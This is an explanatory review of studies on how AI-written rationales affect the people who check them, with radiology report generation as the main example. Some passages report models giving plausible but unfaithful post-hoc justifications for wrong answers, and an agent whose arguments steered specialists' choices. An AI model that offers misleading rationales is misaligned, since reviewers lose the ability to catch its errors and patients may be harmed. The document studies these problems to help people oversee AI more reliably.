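# Persuasive written rationales from language and vision-language models, and how they affect human checking

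## What a written rationale is and what a reviewer needs from it

A language model writes text by predicting one word after another. A vision-language model (VLM) does the same but takes images as well as text as input. Both now often give a rationale with their answers, meaning text offered in support of the answer, whether or not it reflects how the model got there. When a person has to approve the answer, the rationale may help them catch the model's errors, or it may make a wrong answer easier to accept. Medical imaging is a hard case because a model can write a sentence about an X-ray based on what such reports usually contain, without using the image.

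### Three kinds of text

A chain of thought, or reasoning trace, is step-by-step text that a model writes before its answer, while a post-hoc explanation is a justification it writes after the answer is fixed. *Believing without Seeing* (He, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025) writes the first order as IQ → Ea and the second as IQ → aE, where I is an image, Q a question, E the explanation and a the answer. A word can influence only the words after it, so a chain of thought may or may not have shaped the answer, but a post-hoc explanation cannot have.

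The chest X-ray system in *Fool Me Once?* (2024), by Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, generates its rationales post hoc. A classifier picks a diagnosis, such as pneumonia, and a text generator then receives that diagnosis together with the image features and writes the supporting evidence. The generator writes in support of the diagnosis even when it is wrong.

Findings text is the part of a radiology report that describes what the image shows. It covers normal observations as well as disease and medical devices, with their location, severity and change since earlier scans (Sharma, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025, *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting*). A separate section, the impression, gives a short summary. Nobody asks for findings text as a justification, but it serves as one because it is the stated evidence for the impression.

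### How a model writes a sentence about a picture

The report generator that Khan, Husain and colleagues (2026) built in *RadJEPA* has a common layout. An image encoder turns the X-ray into lists of numbers. A small network, the projector, converts these into the form in which the language model represents words. The language model then takes in the converted image, an instruction to describe the findings and everything it has written so far, and assigns a probability to each possible next word:

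$$p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

Here $x$ is the image, $y_t$ the next word and $y_{<t}$ all the words before it. The model picks a word, appends it and repeats. Training adjusts the model to make the reports radiologists wrote more probable. That objective doesn't reward a word more for being based on the image. If the preceding text already makes a word nearly certain, the model can predict it well without using the image.

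A model's language prior is what it expects to be true from text alone, before looking at the particular image. Long, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Language Prior of LVLMs by Contrasting Chain-of-Embedding*, give the example of a VLM that answers "yellow" when asked the colour of a green banana in an image. They attribute this error to imbalanced training, in which the language part was trained on far more data, with far more computing, than the part that connects it to images.

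Radiology reports are unusually predictable text. In *MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a large publicly available database of labeled chest radiographs*, Johnson, Pollard and colleagues (2019) ran automatic labelling tools over the reports in a standard training set. The tools found pneumothorax (air trapped between the lung and the chest wall) denied in 42,335 studies (18.6%) and affirmed in 9,317 (4.1%). So when a model states whether there is a pneumothorax, the text statistics favour denial by about 4.5 to 1. On a crude Bayesian estimate, affirming becomes more likely than denying only when the evidence in the image is more than about 4.5 times as probable with a pneumothorax as without one. A collapsed lung will provide evidence that strong, but a faint line at the top of the lung may not, in an image shrunk to 224 by 224 pixels as in *RadJEPA*. Once the model has written "no pleural effusion or", the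 text favours denial even more strongly.

The doctor's stated reason for a scan also affects whether the report explicitly rules out a condition. *Pragmatic Radiology Report Generation* (Nguyen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) examined reports that did not raise pneumothorax as a definite or possible finding. Of these, 42.7% explicitly denied it when the reason for the scan mentioned the condition, compared with 9.1% when it did not. Radiologists are right to write this way, because they are answering the doctor's question. But a model can learn when to write that there is no pneumothorax without learning to recognize one in the image. It can also copy phrases it has no basis for. *Automated Structured Radiology Report Generation with Rich Clinical Context* (2025) describes models that learn to write "unchanged" with no earlier scan to compare. Systems that put similar patients' reports into the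 prompt add another textual source of findings, and *When Retrieval Hurts* (2026) documents drafts with findings that appear in the retrieved reports but not in the patient's own reference report.

*Encoder-decoder models for chest X-ray report generation* (Babar, van Laarhoven and Marchiori, 2021) found that a model with no access to the X-ray reached a diagnostic accuracy of 0.91 on one public dataset, against 0.877 for a popular model that used it. That result reflects the scoring as much as the models, and image encoders have improved a great deal since. But models still have priors learned in training, and a better encoder does not by itself remove them. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) points to recent analyses in which the useful visual information was present inside the model but the model did not use it.

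### Four properties that come apart

Plausibility is how convincing a rationale is to a reader. Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024) argue in *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* that current training favours plausibility, because models learn from large amounts of human writing and then from human feedback, and both push them towards text that resembles good reasoning.

Factual correctness is whether the statements in the rationale are true, which is separate from whether the answer is right. Kayser and colleagues had three radiologists rate the two separately. In one case, the system wrongly suggested bleeding in the lungs, but the radiologists rated its explanations highly.

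Faithfulness is how accurately a rationale reflects what produced the model's answer. Nobody can observe this directly in a large model, so researchers rely on indirect tests. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that the results of these tests can vary across tasks and models.

Visual grounding is the degree to which a statement about an image depends on the content of that image. It is easy to confuse with correctness. He and colleagues score Visual Fidelity by turning an explanation into yes-or-no questions about the picture and counting how many a second model answers with "yes". This measures whether the explanation agrees with the picture. A model that writes "no pneumothorax" regardless of the image will agree with every normal chest X-ray, even though its statement does not depend on any of them.

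A rationale can have some of the four properties without the others, as a constructed example shows. Suppose a chest film has a small pneumothorax at the top of the right lung, and a VLM writes "no pneumothorax" in its draft report and gives a reason. The table shows three ways this could happen, plus the same behavior on a normal film.

| Constructed case | Plausible | Correct | Faithful | Grounded |
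|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small pneumothorax. The model denies it from habit and adds "lung markings reach the chest wall on both sides" | Yes | No | No | No |
| Small pneumothorax. The model picks up the fine line at its edge, takes it for a fold of skin and writes exactly that | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Small pneumothorax. The model denies it and adds "reports like this one seldom mention any" | No | No | Yes | No |
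| Normal film. The model writes the same words as in the top row, from the same habit | Yes | Yes | No | No |

The top and bottom rows contain identical text, so someone who reads only the draft cannot tell them apart. Checking that wording against fifty normal films shows nothing about whether it will be correct for the fifty-first. The draft with the skin-fold error is just as wrong, but it is more useful to a reviewer because it identifies the line that the reviewer should look at again.

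Khan and colleagues found errors of this kind when they re-examined 200 cases whose reference reports mention a pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) or a pneumothorax. In 33 of them, their system denied both conditions although one was present. With a rival image encoder, the count was 37. They link the error to correlations between the two conditions in the training data, which is a reasonable guess, though the counts alone cannot establish it. In their study of drafts, Sharma and colleagues class a false denial as a sentence error, distinct from an omission. The distinction matters for checking because a false denial implies that someone has already looked for the condition, while an omission leaves the question open.

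### The hope behind explanations

Rule-based programs that explained medical diagnoses are decades old. Hendricks, Akata and colleagues (2016) began the modern line of work with *Generating Visual Explanations*. They trained a network to name a bird's species and give reasons, such as a western grebe's long white neck, pointed yellow beak and red eye. They distinguished introspection, which describes how the network reached its output, from justification, which describes how the visible evidence fits that output. They chose justification as more useful for non-experts, and openly set faithfulness aside.

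They did require each sentence to fit both the species and the particular photograph. One comparison model received only the species name, and it wrote the same sentence for every grebe. Their own model was rewarded during training when a separate classifier could guess the species from the sentence alone. A list of typical grebe features would earn that reward whether or not the photograph showed them, so the fit to the image had to come from the rest of the training. A follow-up, *Grounding Visual Explanations* (2018), acknowledged that earlier models could not correct text that the image did not support, and added a component to judge whether the text was relevant to the image.

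For text, the founding work is *e-SNLI* (2018), by Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues. They paid people to explain in writing why one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and hoped that such explanations would let end-users judge a model's reliability. A model that saw only the second sentence of each pair, though the task requires both, still got 66 of 100 labels right by exploiting telltale words. A model with the same restricted view produced correct explanations for only about 7 of the 100, so someone reading the explanations ought to notice when a model relies on such shortcuts.

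When the network chose a label first and then explained it, label accuracy was 84%, and 35% of the explanations that accompanied correct labels were correct. When it explained first and derived the label from the explanation, label accuracy fell to just under 82%, but the share of correct explanations rose to 64%.

These were small networks, and their clumsy sentences helped give them away. Larger models can write a competent case for either side. Agarwal and colleagues reproduce an exchange in which a model judges the sentence "David Silva took a throw-in" plausible, with the rationale that throw-ins are common in football. With the order of the answer options swapped, it judges the same sentence implausible, with the rationale that midfielders do not usually take throw-ins.

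### What has to be true for the hope to work

To help a reviewer, a rationale must differ between right and wrong answers in a way the reviewer can detect. He and colleagues tested several automatic scores of explanation quality for this, using three VLMs and 500 questions from each of three visual tasks. They measured each score's discriminability, which is its average over correct answers minus its average over incorrect ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, commonsense plausibility differed by 0.011 and Visual Fidelity, which compares the text with the picture, by 0.106. Multiplying Visual Fidelity by a measure of how well the explanation rules out other answers raised the difference to 0.161. In this test, how reasonable a text sounded carried almost no information about whether the answer was right, while comparing the text with the picture carried some. This ordering makes sense, although the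 models are no longer recent and a computed plausibility score is only a stand-in for human judgement.

The reviewer must also be able to check the text. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that an explanation is useful for decisions only to the extent that it allows such checking. In their main example, an AI claims that a maze has a way out and draws the path, which a person can trace in seconds without solving the maze. Of the 29 published results in their table, they judged that five had explanations that allowed such checking. Those five are also the only ones in which the explanation clearly helped the person and AI together outperform either alone. Fok and Weld made those judgements with the outcomes already published, so the pattern is only suggestive.

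A faulty path does not prove that the maze has no way out, and a similar problem arises in radiology. A reviewer can check "small pneumothorax at the top of the right lung" by looking in one place, but checking "no pneumothorax" takes the same search of both lungs that they would have made without the draft. A saliency map, the heat map of image regions that most influenced a prediction, at least indicates a location, though not how the model interpreted it.

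Fok and Weld conclude that faithfulness matters little for a single decision, a view many researchers resist. They argue that a reason is useful only if the reviewer can verify it, whether or not the model invented it. Agarwal and colleagues hold that faithfulness is critical in high-stakes uses, but their position is closer to Fok and Weld's than it looks, because they warn about a doctor who accepts an explanation without any sanity check. A radiologist who has the film and time to study it can manage with an unfaithful explanation, but one who lacks either has to trust the explanation itself. He and colleagues illustrate the problem with a VLM that wrongly answers "noon" when asked the time of day in a photograph, citing the shadows and a clock on a building. The explanation leaves out the time on the clock, which anyone with the photograph could read.

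### Over-reliance and automation bias

Over-reliance means accepting the AI's answer when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated suggestion over contrary evidence, or to let it replace one's own search. Over-reliance is an outcome that can be counted, and automation bias is only one possible cause of it, though people often use the two terms interchangeably. For example, a junior doctor who searches the film carefully, fails to see a small pneumothorax and signs an AI draft report that omits it has over-relied without automation bias. Since the doctor was already checking carefully, a pointer to the right spot might have helped more than a better habit of checking.

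Fok and Weld object to judging reliance by outcomes. If a person is right 60% of the time and the AI 99.999%, deferring to the AI is sensible even when it turns out to be wrong. They would call reliance appropriate whenever the AI is expected to do better than the person. This is a fairer standard for judging people, but it is less useful for deciding whether to show reviewers a rationale. That decision requires knowing how many wrong answers reviewers accept with the rationale and without it.

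Error recovery requires a reviewer to reject a wrong answer and give the right one. A reviewer who distrusts the draft and deletes "no pneumothorax" has avoided over-reliance, but the patient benefits only if the report then records the pneumothorax.

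## How to measure whether a rationale helps reviewers

An experiment needs items with established right answers, so that the experimenter knows whether each AI answer is right or wrong. Reviewers judge the items under three conditions: with no AI, with the AI's answer alone, and with the answer plus its rationale. The items and AI answers are the same in both AI conditions, so any difference between those conditions comes from the rationale. The experimenter has to measure this difference separately for right and wrong AI answers, because rationales can help reviewers judge one group and harm their judgment of the other.

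### The arms without a rationale

The study arm with no AI shows what reviewers would catch without help. In *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making*, Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues (2024) asked online participants to look for a letter T among similar L shapes. Unaided participants found about 74% of the Ts. Other participants saw boxes drawn by a simulated detector, and they found less than 70% of the Ts it failed to mark, even though they were recruited from a pool of workers with a better record. The comparison with the unaided group was needed to show that the detector made people worse at finding the Ts it missed.

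The answer-only arm is the most important one to keep. Suppose reviewers are right 70% of the time alone, 82% with the answer, and 80% with the answer and a rationale. Without the answer-only arm, a study would appear to show that the rationale raised accuracy by ten points, when it actually lowered it by two. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) describes a less expensive way to separate the two effects, by showing the same person the prediction first and the explanation afterwards. But people may already have made up their minds before they read the explanation.

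If the budget allows, it is worth adding another arm in which reviewers see a text of similar length that contains no useful information. Fok and Weld cite evidence that the mere presence of an explanation can raise trust, in one case regardless of its quality.

### Why ratings are not enough

Asking reviewers whether they trusted the system or found the text useful is much easier than measuring their behaviour, but their answers do not necessarily show whether they rely on the AI in the right cases. Raees and Papangelis (2026) reach this conclusion in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments that measured reliance through behaviour, 20 of which also collected subjective ratings. They note that someone may trust a system just because it agrees with them.

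People's ratings correlate with how readily they accept an AI's advice. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, self-reported reliance correlated with following the AI's recommendation (r = 0.425), but someone who follows every recommendation also follows the bad ones. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, participants who accepted a biased AI's advice more freely made more errors as a result, and they also tended to rate the AI as more helpful (r = 0.43).

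Reviewers' confidence is also a poor guide to whether a rationale helps. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants supervised a programming agent and were often highly confident while missing its silent defects. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a new interface for checking an agent's work. People using it found errors faster and felt more confident, but were not meaningfully more accurate.

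### Measures of what reviewers do

Five measures cover most of what a study needs to report.

| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Acceptance of correct answers, $A_c$ | correct AI answers accepted ÷ all correct AI answers |
| Acceptance of wrong answers, $A_w$ | wrong AI answers accepted ÷ all wrong AI answers |
| Error recovery | wrong AI answers rejected and replaced with the right one ÷ all wrong AI answers |
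| Discrimination, $D$ | $A_c - A_w$ |
| False trust, $F$ | wrong AI answers accepted ÷ all AI answers accepted |

$A_w$ is over-reliance expressed as a rate. Error recovery is at most $1 - A_w$, and equals $1 - A_w$ when there are only two possible answers. $D$ is zero for someone who accepts 80% of everything, right or wrong. Where reviewers grade their agreement on a scale, a study can instead report how often a wrong answer gets a lower grade than a correct one. This figure was 77% in *EduPanel* (2026), where experts checked an AI's assessments of teaching videos. With a fixed cut-off on the same scale, the experts caught 44% of the planted errors and raised false alarms on 10% of the correct outputs.

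False trust and overall accuracy also depend on how often the AI is wrong. If $e$ is the share of wrong AI answers, then

$$F = \frac{e A_w}{e A_w + (1-e) A_c}, \qquad \text{accuracy} = (1-e)A_c + e(1-A_w)$$

where accuracy is the share of AI answers that reviewers rightly accept or rightly reject. Now suppose a rationale makes people accept $\delta$ more of everything, without helping them tell right from wrong. Accuracy changes by $(1-2e)\delta$. With an AI that is wrong a quarter of the time, ten points of extra acceptance add five points of accuracy, although reviewers catch fewer errors than before.

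Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) observed something close to this in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*. Their 240 participants judged whether used cars were overpriced, with advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. Written explanations raised acceptance of correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. Rejection of wrong advice went from 40.0% to 37.7%, a change that could easily be due to chance. Accuracy rose by about three points, so reporting only accuracy would have made the explanations look like a success. Accuracy was the most common measure in Raees and Papangelis's sample, used in 16 of the 22 studies.

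Most of those studies used a two-step procedure, in which people answer first, then see the AI's advice and may revise. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) sets out two further measures that this procedure allows. Relative AI reliance is how often people ended up right when they had started out wrong and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance is how often people kept their answer when they had started out right and the AI was wrong. Studies need both measures. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that used examples led to higher relative AI reliance than explanations that listed important features, but to lower relative self-reliance than no explanation.

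Recording a person's first answer is useful because agreement with the AI is ambiguous on its own. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that nobody can infer reliance when the first answer already matched the AI's. But the two relative measures leave out every case in which the person and the AI both start out wrong. If a rationale sent a radiologist back to the film to find a pneumothorax that she and the AI had both missed, neither measure would count this, though it is about the most useful thing a rationale could do for someone who checks drafts. Asking for a first answer also makes people search for themselves, which a reviewer with a finished draft may not do.

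Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, separate how often people follow the AI from how well they choose when to follow it. They look at cases where a person's own answer differs from the AI's. Let $S$ be the person's average score and $S^*$ that of an ideal decision-maker with the same information. $S_m$ is the ideal score for someone who follows the AI exactly as often as the person did, and $S_0$ is the better of always following the AI and never following it. Then

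$$\text{reliance loss} = \frac{S^* - S_m}{S^* - S_0}, \qquad \text{discrimination loss} = \frac{S_m - S}{S^* - S_0}$$

The two losses need different remedies. Telling people how accurate the AI is may fix reliance loss. Reducing discrimination loss requires information that differs from case to case, which a rationale is supposed to provide. Guo and colleagues also note that an explanation adds nothing for their ideal decision-maker, who already uses all the information in the case and the AI's answer. An explanation can therefore help only by making up for human limits, for example by pointing out a feature the reviewer overlooked.

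### Five conditions and eight exam problems

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) compared showing people several kinds of rationale with showing them only the answer. No group worked without AI. They recruited high-school graduates online, 25 per condition, and gave each person eight problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering institutes. The model DeepSeek R1 had answered four correctly and four wrongly. Participants judged whether each answer was correct, and were paid $3 plus $0.25 for each correct judgement.

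One group saw only the answer. A second also saw R1's full reasoning trace, and a third saw the answer with another model's summary of the trace. The fourth read a post-hoc explanation of why the answer was correct, written by a model that had received only the problem and R1's answer. The fifth read arguments for and against the answer. In the published example, where the answer is correct, the case against it mostly lists slips a solver might have made, such as forgetting a factor of one half.

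These are the published results, in per cent, with discrimination added by subtraction.

| Shown to participants | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discrimination (points) | False trust | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4 | 54.2 | 6.2 | 47.3 | 53.8 |
| Post-hoc explanation | 74.0 | 58.0 | 16.0 | 43.9 | 58.3 |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0 | 54.0 | 21.0 | 41.9 | 60.4 |
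| Summary of the trace | 66.0 | 51.0 | 15.0 | 43.6 | 56.2 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7 | 46.9 | 20.8 | 40.9 | 60.4 |

Many papers give only precision and recall, from which a reader can recover the acceptance of wrong answers. Recall is $A_c$, precision is $1 - F$, and rearranging the formula for false trust gives

$$A_w = \text{recall} \times \frac{1-\text{precision}}{\text{precision}} \times \frac{1-e}{e}$$

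For the answer-only group, Palod and colleagues report a precision of 53.3% and a recall of 60.9%. Half the answers were wrong, so the last factor is 1 and $A_w$ is 53.4%. The same calculation gives 58.5% for the post-hoc explanation, 55.3% for the trace, 52.0% for the summary and 46.9% for the arguments on both sides. All five are within about a point of the published rates, but that difference changes the result for the trace, which is very slightly better than the answer alone in the published rates and slightly worse in the calculated ones.

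Whether rationales appear to help reviewers depends on the measure. According to the paper's introduction, traces and post-hoc explanations increase false trust over the answer-only baseline, but in its table false trust is highest with the answer alone. The paper acknowledges this in a footnote and attributes it to the participants' limited knowledge. Post-hoc explanations led people to accept about 4 more of every 100 wrong answers and about 14 more of every 100 correct ones. False trust fell because wrong answers made up a smaller share of the answers people accepted, even though people accepted wrong answers at the highest rate of the five conditions.

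Palod and colleagues also conclude that only the arguments for and against improved people's ability to tell correct answers from wrong ones, but their figures do not support this. People did so just as well with the reasoning trace, and with the summary they also accepted more correct answers and fewer wrong ones. Acceptance of wrong answers was lowest with the arguments for and against, seven points below the answer alone.

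A seven-point difference is small for a sample of this size. Each condition has roughly 100 judgements of wrong answers, so the 95% margin of error on the difference between two conditions is about 14 points either way. The true margin is wider, because each person contributed four of those judgements and half of them concerned the same two problems. Palod and colleagues report no intervals or significance tests for these figures. To detect a seven-point difference reliably, a study would need about 185 people per condition, each judging four wrong answers. Presenting arguments on both sides looks promising, but it is still unclear whether any of the four rationales changed how often people accepted wrong answers.

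Because there are so many measures to choose from, experimenters should name the main one before collecting data, as Mishra and colleagues did. For checking AI drafts, the best candidates are acceptance of wrong answers and error recovery. Experimenters should also report acceptance of correct answers, because otherwise a format could score best by making people reject everything. False trust is more useful for someone who receives an approved report, such as a doctor, and wants to know how likely it is to be wrong.

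### How often the AI is wrong

Palod and colleagues had good reason to make half of the answers wrong. At $e = 0.5$ the term $(1-2e)\delta$ is zero, so nobody can gain accuracy just by accepting more answers, right and wrong alike. An error rate that high also yields many wrong answers to analyse. But an AI in use may be wrong only a few per cent of the time, which changes both the arithmetic and how people behave.

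As a rough illustration, suppose the AI is wrong 3% of the time and the acceptance rates in the table stay the same. Out of 1,000 answers, reviewers with post-hoc explanations would accept 17 wrong ones and reject 252 correct ones. With arguments for and against, they would accept 14 wrong ones and reject 313 correct ones. Accuracy would now be higher with post-hoc explanations, at 73% compared with 67%. Whether catching three more errors is worth 61 more needless rejections depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does, and in radiology the difference is large.

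The acceptance rates would probably change, however. Matzen and colleagues varied their detector's accuracy from 50% to 95%. When it drew a box around an L, participants only had to look inside the box to see the error, and with the less accurate detectors they nearly always did. With the 95% detector they did so significantly less often, though each participant was shown only two such errors.

People also miss rare targets when no AI is involved. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* added test cases to the normal workload of a practice with 14 breast radiologists, which raised the share of cancers from about 0.3% to about 1%. The radiologists missed more cancers in that workload than in a laboratory session where cancers were common. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, radiologists read a set with many added cancers, without AI. They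 caught more of the cancers and raised more false alarms than the original screening had.

*Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes a case where a full check takes 27 minutes and a missed error wastes ten hours, so checking saves time only if the error rate exceeds 4.5%. A reviewer who checks everything in a study with 50% errors may reasonably skip most checks when the error rate is 2%. Such a study is therefore more likely to underestimate than overestimate how often reviewers accept wrong answers in everyday use. The comparison between formats may also change, because people who don't expect errors may not read a rationale that helps people who do.

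At a realistic error rate of 3%, each arm of a study needs more than 3,300 judgements to include 100 wrong answers. One compromise is to run the same comparison at two or three error rates and look at the trend. Another is to plant a few wrong drafts in routine work, as the breast-screening researchers did with cancers, with someone ready to correct them before they reach a patient.

### Reviewers, pay and feedback

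Participants who gain nothing from being right may not bother to check. *Incentive-Tuning* (2026) found that, of 88 papers describing how they paid participants, 41 mentioned only a flat fee. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) reports that the studies with clear automation bias mostly used online workers with no stake in the task, while studies of experts doing familiar work found little or none. Because the two groups differed in both expertise and motivation, we can't tell which of them matters. A bonus should also reflect how serious each kind of mistake is. Palod and colleagues paid the same for spotting a wrong answer as for accepting a correct one, but missing a pneumothorax, for example, is worse than taking a needless second look.

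Feedback lets people learn how far to trust the AI. Matzen and colleagues gave participants no feedback. Among those who saw the detector with 50% accuracy, participants who overestimated its accuracy answered correctly on 67% of the cases it got wrong, compared with 85% for those who judged its accuracy correctly. Reviewers of medical drafts seldom find out promptly what they missed, so a study that corrects them after every case will probably make them look better than they are at work.

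Reviewers differ a great deal in skill, and having each of them work in every condition cancels out those differences. Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, had six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays four times, once without AI and then three times with made-up AI results, 12 of them wrong. This design collects more data from a few scarce experts, but they may remember cases, and because the session without AI came first, practice could be mistaken for an effect of the AI. Rotating different sets of cases through the conditions avoids both problems. The number of items on which the AI is wrong matters as much as the number of people. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, people followed bad advice on 60.6% of trials with a more transparent system and 51.3% without it, but with only eight such trials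 per person, the difference was compatible with chance.

Finally, results may depend on whether participants can check the answer themselves. Palod and colleagues chose people who mostly could not, because anyone who can solve the problem does not need the explanation. Fok and Weld argue that a rationale is useful only when it makes checking possible, which is a reason to choose people who can check. Among participants who said they knew the solution, accuracy was 80% with the answer alone and 61.5% with arguments for and against it. Among those who thought they might solve the problem given time, accuracy was 47.4% with the answer alone and 64.0% with the arguments. These groups are small and based on participants' own reports. Still, a radiologist with the film on the screen is closer to the people who can check, so results from people who cannot may not carry over to radiologists.

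## Whether written rationales lead people to accept wrong answers

In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2024) report an early experiment in which 80 crowdworkers checked factual claims. Some read a language model's explanation of why a claim was true or false, while others used a search engine. Those who read explanations worked significantly faster and were about as accurate, but they over-relied on the model when its explanation was wrong. Since overall accuracy was similar, the explanations presumably helped on the claims that the model had judged correctly.

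Si and colleagues also had the model argue both why the claim might be true and why it might be false. This reduced over-reliance, but people still did not do significantly better than with a search engine. Another group received both the search results and the explanation, and did no better than people who received only the search results. They may have read the passages less carefully because they had an explanation, or the explanation may have added nothing to the passages.

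The experiment was small, with 16 people per condition. Comparing explanations with search also doesn't show whether the explanation or the model's verdict misled people, since a bare "false" might have misled just as many.

### The same answer with and without an explanation

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment in which 308 people answered difficult questions with help from a fictional model called Theta. The researchers had prepared Theta's responses in advance using ChatGPT and the AI search engine Perplexity. Theta's answer was either right or wrong, with or without an explanation, and with or without links to sources. Every participant saw all eight combinations.

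People were more likely to rely on Theta's answer, right or wrong, when it came with an explanation. This confirms the main finding of Si and colleagues with a larger sample and a better control. There is less evidence that arguing both sides helps, because the reduction in over-reliance that Palod and colleagues found was within the margin of error.

Links to sources, by contrast, lowered reliance on wrong answers. They also raised reliance on correct ones, though by less than explanations did. Links could have increased reliance on wrong answers if people had taken them as a sign of quality without clicking on them. Kim and colleagues mention an earlier study in which participants rarely clicked.

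Some explanations for wrong answers also contradicted themselves, and people relied on those answers less than on wrong answers with no explanation. So a rationale with a visible flaw can help people reject an error. The evidence for this is weaker than for the other results. The researchers used contradictions that the models happened to produce, which appeared in 3 of the 12 explanations for wrong answers. Those three questions may have differed from the others in some other way, for example by being easier.

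Before the main experiment, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people use ChatGPT while thinking aloud. One said that the more explanation it gave, the more they could rely on it. Similarly, in the main experiment, people were more confident in their own answers and less likely to ask a follow-up question when they were given an explanation, sources or both. Asking fewer follow-up questions gave them fewer chances to discover an error.

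### Screening proposals without an answer key

Many reviewers make judgements that they can't check in a reference book. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of 228 evaluators who made 3,002 decisions about 48 proposals submitted to a health competition run by MIT Solve, which funds social ventures. Seventy-two of the evaluators were Solve staff, judges and affiliates, and the other 156 were students or recent graduates.

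The language model GPT-4 assessed each proposal against five criteria, such as whether a prototype existed and whether the quality justified an outside reviewer's time. The researchers set its threshold to reject more than half of the 48 proposals, and it passed 20. Each evaluator worked in two of three conditions: with no AI, with GPT-4's pass-or-reject recommendation, or with the recommendation and a rationale of about 200 words. In every condition, they had the full application and a timer that counted down from two and a half minutes.

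*The Narrative AI Advantage?*, an earlier version of the paper by Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, gives the percentage of decisions that matched the AI's. The column for evaluators without AI shows how often they agreed with it without seeing its recommendations.

| AI's recommendation | No AI | Recommendation only | Recommendation and rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 78 | 88 | 88 |
| Reject | 38 | about 60 | about 65 |
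| All proposals | 54 | 73 | 75 |

Most of the increase came from the recommendation. The rationale added about two percentage points overall, all on proposals the AI recommended rejecting. Its effect was larger for criteria that call for personal judgement, where adding a rationale made people follow the AI 12 points more often. Experts and students responded similarly.

Agreement with the AI is a problem only when the AI is wrong. In this study, a wrong rejection is one where the AI recommended rejecting a proposal that experts thought should advance. Charles Ayoubi, one of the researchers, explains in ESSEC Knowledge's podcast *The Human-AI Oversight Paradox* that the experts rated every proposal separately. There were four experts, according to *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a summary of the study by the consultancy Okoone. The benchmark is therefore the opinion of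 a few well-informed people, and it doesn't show whether a venture later succeeded.

Ayoubi says that evaluators overrode 80% of the AI's wrong rejections when they saw only the recommendation, but 40% when they also read the rationale. This would be a very large effect, and it probably rests on few proposals. Across all of the AI's rejections, the rationale raised agreement by only about five points. Unless the rationale made people less likely to follow correct rejections, a 40-point change on the wrong ones fits that small rise only if at most one rejection in eight was wrong, or three or four of the 28. About 21 people judged each proposal in each condition, but a few unusually persuasive rationales could still account for most of the effect. The percentages also come from different stages of the analysis, and Ayoubi gave his in conversation.

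The 2025 version concludes that people given an AI recommendation, with or without a rationale, made better decisions than people working alone, and that the rationale brought no further improvement. In a newer revision, which Wright (2026) quotes in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, the rationale again added no improvement, but only people given the recommendation without a rationale made better decisions than people working alone.

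The revision attributes the harm to "substituting persuasive text for independent verification". This is plausible because reading 200 words takes most people more than half a minute, yet decision times did not differ between conditions. Any time people spent on the rationale must therefore have come from something else, probably reading the application. Evaluators who clicked around the interface more overrode more of the AI's rejections on factual criteria, especially when they had a rationale. But they may have clicked more because they already doubted the recommendation.

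De Freitas, Israeli and colleagues (2026), in *Innovating with Generative AI*, advise firms to withhold AI rationales from people who screen ideas. This advice is reasonable for hurried screening with a model set to reject most proposals, where wrong rejections are the more likely error. The experiment provides weaker evidence about reviewers who have time to use the rationale as a guide to the application.

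Specialists can be led just as easily when the evidence supports more than one choice. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 practitioners of causal inference, the statistical study of cause and effect, to analyse data with an AI agent. At four points in the analysis, a coin flip decided which of two defensible options the agent would favour, and the agent then made the best honest case for it. Participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. When they later justified their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments and only 15% mentioned the agent. Neither option was wrong, so this is not over-reliance. No group saw the agent's preference without its arguments, so the arguments may explain only part of the effect. Still, a reviewer's written reasons are weak evidence of an independent check if they may have come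 from the AI.

### Making the rationale more persuasive

If rationales work by persuading people, more persuasive ones should have a stronger effect. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, tested this with 320 online participants. Half used facts such as age and education to judge whether a person earned more than a certain income. The other half used facts such as study time and absences to judge whether a secondary-school student had passed a class. GPT-4o supplied a prediction for each case and was right about three-quarters of the time on income and two-thirds on students.

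For each task, one group saw only the prediction, and the other groups also saw a rationale in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. Each group had 40 people. The rationale appeared word by word, as in a chatbot, to encourage people to read it. Everyone judged 20 cases and learned after each one whether they had been right.

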